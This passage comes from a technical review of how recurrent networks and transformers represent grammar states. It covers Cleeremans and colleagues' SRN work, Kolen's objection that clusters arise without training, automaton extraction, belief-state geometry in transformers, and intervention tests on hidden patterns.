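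The ordinary SRN fitted the reaction times poorly because it depended too heavily on the grammar. People were also faster when they had recently made the same response or seen the same pair of positions. Cleeremans and McClelland revised the model so that responses stayed partly active for a few steps and each weight change had a temporary component. The revised model explained about 81% of the variance late in training. Like the volunteers, it was sensitive to three items of context but hardly at all to a fourth. Cleeremans and McClelland had found the added effects in the same data and chosen the settings by trial and error, so the close fit is less impressive than a successful prediction would have been.

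In later experiments, people's learning did not match the SRN's. Cleeremans and Destrebecqz (1997), in *Incremental Sequence Learning*, describe a 1993 study in which Cleeremans gave people the biased and unbiased versions of an embedded grammar. People learned the long-distance dependency in both versions, but the SRN learned it only in the biased one. That grammar allowed gaps as short as one item, which may explain why people succeeded where the 1991 volunteers had not.

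This weakens the argument from natural language considerably. Even if sentences contain the helpful bias, people seem able to learn without it. Cleeremans and Destrebecqz found a similar mismatch when they varied the order of training. The SRN learned only if short gaps came first, while people learned either way. They suggested replacing the SRN with a network that must reproduce its current input and context as well as predict the next item, so that training rewards keeping information that is not yet useful.

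## Whether the clusters show learned states, and what later work found

### Clusters in a random network

Researchers were already using cluster analysis to study hidden units before 1989. In 1987, Sejnowski and Rosenberg applied it to NETtalk, a network that learned to read English text aloud, and found that its hidden units separated vowels from consonants. But NETtalk had no recurrent connections. Kolen argued in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* (1994) that in recurrent networks the clusters appear without any learning.

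Kolen took a network with two hidden units, drew its weights at random from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and never trained it. Kolen then fed it every Reber string of up to eight letters, and its hidden patterns still formed tight groups.

The reason is the same shrinking of differences that makes an SRN lose early letters. Unless the weights from the context units are large, two patterns that receive the same letter end up closer together. Suppose each step multiplies distances by at most L, with L below 1, and let D be the largest possible distance between two patterns. If two strings share their last k letters, their hidden patterns are then no further apart than:

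L^k D

With weights drawn as Kolen drew them, L is below 1 more than 99% of the time. The last letter therefore determines roughly where the pattern lies, the letter before it narrows the position further, and so on back through the string. Kolen compared this to fractals, in which repeated shrinking maps give each point an "address", and in a recurrent network the address is the string read backwards.

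This matters a great deal for the Reber grammar, because the last two symbols always fix the node:

| Node | Last two symbols (B is the begin symbol) |
|---|---|
| 1 | BT, TS, SS |
| 2 | BP, PT, TT, XT, XX, PX |
| 3 | TX, SX, VP |
| 4 | PV, TV, XV |
| 5 | VV, XS, PS |

These are the only 18 pairs that can occur, and each appears at only one node. So if a random network keeps the pairs apart, each of its groups already belongs to a single node. Kolen concluded that the "single most cited 'discovery' attributed to recurrent network training" had nothing to do with training.

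The table also limits what the 1989 behavioural tests can show, because a machine that remembered only two symbols would pass them all, including the test on strings of more than 100 letters.

Parity, the odd-or-even task that van Rossem and Saxe used, would have been harder, because remembering only the last k symbols is not enough for any fixed k. A one followed by k zeros and a zero followed by k zeros end in the same k symbols but need opposite answers. A network that shrinks every difference between hidden patterns also fails, because the zeros bring the patterns for these two strings ever closer together. Kolen's explanation therefore can't account for networks that solve parity on long strings.

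### What training changed

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had themselves reported clusters in an untrained network, as Kolen acknowledged. Before training on their simplified grammar of 12 strings, the hidden patterns formed one cluster for each letter, subdivided by the letters that came before it.

Training then changed which patterns belonged together. After 100 passes, the patterns for P and S had joined the one for the begin symbol, because X or S can follow all three. T and V formed another group. By about the 700th pass, the pattern for a final S had moved away from the pattern for the other S and joined the one for a final V. The shrinking of differences cannot explain this last change, because shrinking brings together strings that end in the same letters, and S and V differ.

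Kolen's own cluster tree supports this reply. The random network seems to have grouped strings by their last letter. TS, SS and XS are next to each other, although the first two lead to node 1 and XS leads to node 5. XX, which leads to node 2, is next to TX and SX, which lead to node 3. In the trained three-unit network, by contrast, PVV and TXS shared a branch because both end at node 5. (Two labels in Kolen's tree, XP at node 4 and PV at node 5, cannot occur in the grammar and must be slips, but they don't affect these examples.)

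Kolen thought that if the groups exist, one can always choose output weights that give each group the right label. This is true if any output function is allowed, but an output unit in an SRN only adds up weighted activations and compares the sum with a threshold. In effect, it draws one flat boundary through the space of hidden patterns, so the groups that allow a given letter have to be on one side and the rest on the other. Kolen conceded that the prediction task requires the network to arrange its clusters to suit this output layer. But that arrangement is most of what the 1989 paper had presented as learned.

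So Kolen was right that the existence of clusters is not evidence of learning, and the finer divisions by path are not evidence of it either. Grouping by node is much better evidence. Kolen's objection is stronger against the 15-unit network, whose clusters mostly followed the grammar's arcs. All the patterns for an arc share their last letter, so even a random network already partly groups them by arc.

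The comparison is rough because it involves three different networks: the trained one with three hidden units, the untrained one on the simplified grammar, and Kolen's. A cluster tree of the three-unit network before training would have been a better control.

### When regions are not states

Kolen had raised a more general problem in *Fool's Gold* (1993), which also criticized the 1989 paper, among others. Two states of an automaton are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Patterns that are close together can still lead to different outputs for some future inputs.

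Kolen's example was a network with three units that output A if the first unit was below zero and B otherwise. Kolen started the network from a thousand points within 0.01 of one another. By the 17th step, some of the points produced A and others B, and by the 50th they had spread over the network's whole range. A researcher who treated the starting region as a single state would find that it led to different states on different occasions, and might mistake a deterministic network for a random one.

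The choice of regions can also determine what kind of machine the researcher finds. Kolen imagined a point moving around a circle at a steady speed, while an observer notes at regular intervals whether it is on the left or the right. Each run of rights is followed by a run of lefts of almost the same length. Such runs, collected from points moving at many different speeds, form a language that no finite automaton can recognise, because it would have to keep track of how long the first run was. If the observer uses three regions instead of two, the language requires a more powerful machine still, even though the points move as before.

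The first example is a poor match for the 1989 network, whose predictions stayed correct for more than 100 letters. This suggests that small differences did not grow in this way. Applying both of Kolen's objections to the same network would also be odd, since one depends on differences shrinking and the other on their growing.

The point about regions is harder to dismiss because, although the clustering program never saw the node labels, a person had to decide how far up the tree to look for states. In the 15-unit network, choosing a different level would give a different number of states.

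### Extracting automata

Other researchers set out to extract explicit automata from trained networks. Giles and colleagues did this in 1992 with recurrent networks trained on regular languages, and Omlin and Giles published a related method in 1996. The usual procedure divides the hidden patterns into regions, records which region each letter leads to from each region, and merges equivalent states. Kolen accepted that his objections matter less to an engineer who only wants a working automaton and will discard the network. In 2018 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav instead used an algorithm that learns an automaton by querying the network and looking for counterexamples.

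This work is now part of the history of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal workings. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) include Giles and colleagues' 1992 paper, Omlin and Giles's 1996 paper and a 1991 study by Elman in that history. They also see a resemblance between automaton extraction and current attempts to find circuits in language models. They do not cite the earlier 1989 paper. Cleeremans and colleagues compared a network's hidden patterns with a complete list of the correct states, which seems a good reason to include their paper, but they read their tree by eye and did not extract an automaton.

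### Do hidden patterns match the smallest automaton?

Every regular language has a unique smallest automaton. In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained networks on about 500 randomly generated languages, then trained a decoder to work out the state of each language's smallest automaton from the network's hidden pattern. The decoder was often wrong, especially for large automata, and allowing it to be nonlinear did not help. Merging a few of the automaton's states into "superstates" made it much more accurate. The networks apparently blurred some distinctions between the automaton's states, much as some of the three-unit SRNs had failed to separate nodes 1 and 3.

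Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, came closest to answering Kolen. They added noise to the hidden units during training, which pushed the units towards their extreme values, and the hidden patterns settled into compact clusters. In one network, eight clusters reduced to the five states of the smallest automaton. They then moved the hidden patterns out of their clusters, and within a few steps the patterns returned to the correct clusters.

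One of their nine languages was parity. Another consisted of strings that begin with *b* and end with *a*, so the network had to remember the first letter throughout. After training on strings of no more than 100 letters, their networks did this without error for a million letters. Differences within a cluster shrink in such a network, but the clusters stay apart, so a pattern can record a letter from much earlier in the string. This is good evidence that a recurrent network can work as an automaton, but weaker evidence that networks usually do, because the noise was added to encourage this.

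The largest test, by Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), used ordinary training. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* examined 1,350 networks trained on 59 languages and cited Kolen's criticism as a reason for the study. A simple classifier given the correct labels could separate the automaton's states perfectly in 91% of the networks. Clustering without labels did less well. The best setting that gave a reasonable number of clusters allowed eight per automaton state, and every cluster belonged to a single state in 58% of the networks.

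The large number of clusters needed suggests that these networks had redundant states, as the 15-unit SRN did. Another method scored nearly 100%, but it sometimes produced 1,500 clusters from about 2,500 patterns, and clusters that small are almost certain to be pure.

Muškardin and colleagues also followed the clusters during training. As a network's accuracy rose, its clusters matched the automaton better, and the correlation between the two was about 0.9 or more for each of three network types. If the architecture alone produced the match, as Kolen believed, the match should not have improved so steadily with training.

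### Belief states

In the Reber grammar, the letters always reveal the current node. Many processes are less obliging. In a hidden Markov model, a system moves at random between hidden states and emits symbols, and the symbols may leave an observer unsure which state it is in. The best an observer can do is keep a *belief state*, the probabilities of the hidden states given the symbols seen so far. If η is the current list of probabilities, the belief after symbol x is:

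η′ = ηT(x) / sum of the entries of ηT(x)

Here T(x) is a table of the probabilities of emitting x while moving from one state to another. At node 1 of the Reber grammar, for example, X leads to node 3 with probability 0.5. Dividing by the sum, also 0.5, gives node 3 a probability of 1. An ideal observer of Reber strings is always certain of the node, so the grouping by node found in 1989 is a simple special case of a network representing belief states.

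Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for belief states in transformers, the networks behind current language models. One of their processes emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. An observer who does not know where the cycle began can be in any of 36 belief states, and many of these lead to the same prediction for the next bit, as nodes 1 and 3 do.

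Shai and colleagues used linear regression to find the belief states in the transformer's activations, then compared the distances between them. Distances between the true belief states explained 95% of the variation in these distances, while differences in the next-bit predictions explained only 31%. The transformer had evidently kept distinctions that it did not need to predict the next bit. These appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers, which makes sense because the last layer has to encode only the prediction.

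A transformer does not pass a hidden pattern from one step to the next, so it has to build its belief state another way. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that a one-layer transformer starts by adding up a separate correction for each earlier symbol, with less weight on more distant ones. They note that researchers have also found belief states in recurrent networks.

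Kolen's objection applies here as well. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on a process with four hidden states and divided their activations into four clusters. The score measured how much the movements between clusters differed from the true movements between states, so 0 was perfect. When the symbols gave strong clues to the state, trained transformers scored 0.114 and untrained ones 0.120, against 0.379 for shuffled labels, so almost all of the apparent structure was there before training. With weaker clues, trained transformers did clearly better than untrained ones (0.221 against 0.271), and with very weak clues neither kind did better than chance.

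Shai and colleagues had a partial answer to this worry. In another of their processes, the belief states formed gradually during training, and the error fell steadily. Still, an untrained network is an easy control to run, and these results suggest that studies of this type should always include one.

### Swapping hidden patterns

Clusters and decoders show what information is present in a network, but not whether the network uses it. One way to test this is to change the hidden pattern and see whether the network's output changes.

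A cluster tree cannot show whether the network treats two hidden patterns as the same state, because the network might respond to a small difference between them or ignore a large one. Swapping the patterns would test this. For example, TX and PVP both lead to node 3. If the three-unit SRN's hidden patterns after these two strings represent the same state, exchanging them before they go into the context units should leave its predictions correct whatever letters follow. If either is instead replaced with the pattern for TXX, which leads to node 2, the network should predict as if it were at node 2.

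In an SRN, however, the hidden pattern is the network's entire memory. If we swapped the whole pattern between two strings, the network would continue as though it had read the other string, so we would learn only what we could learn by giving both strings the same ending. We would learn more from a partial change, such as replacing each pattern with the average for its node. If the 15-unit network still predicted correctly, its predictions would not depend on its separate clusters for different arcs. The 1989 paper reports no experiment of this kind.

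Abdullah X did something similar with transformers, replacing an activation with the average for one of the four clusters. When the symbols gave strong clues, using the average for the intended state reduced the discrepancy between the output and the correct prediction for that state from 0.785 to 0.323, while using the average for a wrong state increased it to 0.938. With very weak clues, the right and wrong averages worked equally well, so the clusters no longer acted as separate states.

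*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes recurrent networks that keep a count, and experiments that use swaps to transfer the count from one sequence to another. The success of the transfer varied fairly smoothly with the numbers involved, although the task used only whole numbers. The networks had something like a symbol for each number, but the symbols differed by degrees. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues might have expected this result, because the states of a graded state machine also differ by degrees.

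An intervention can also show that a decoder is misleading. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied a transformer that Shai and colleagues had trained. Ordinary linear regression recovered its belief states almost perfectly, but moving the activations along the directions the regression found barely changed the output.

The cause lies in how regression assigns weights. Along each independent direction of variation, the weight is:

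covariance with the belief state / (variance + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights, which is zero in ordinary regression. If the activations hardly vary in some direction, the variance is tiny and even a small covariance produces a very large weight. With a suitable penalty, the regression recovered the belief states less accurately, but moving the activations along its directions changed the output almost exactly as the theory predicted. The error in the output fell from 0.214 to 0.002. The transformer was therefore using its belief states, but the most accurate decoder had identified the wrong directions.

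In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on the combined output of two automata that respond to each other, and found that it represented its beliefs about the two separately. They then replaced only its belief about one automaton, using a belief from a different sequence. This moved the transformer's prediction about 98% of the way to what an ideal observer with the new belief would predict. The method did not work for every process they tried.
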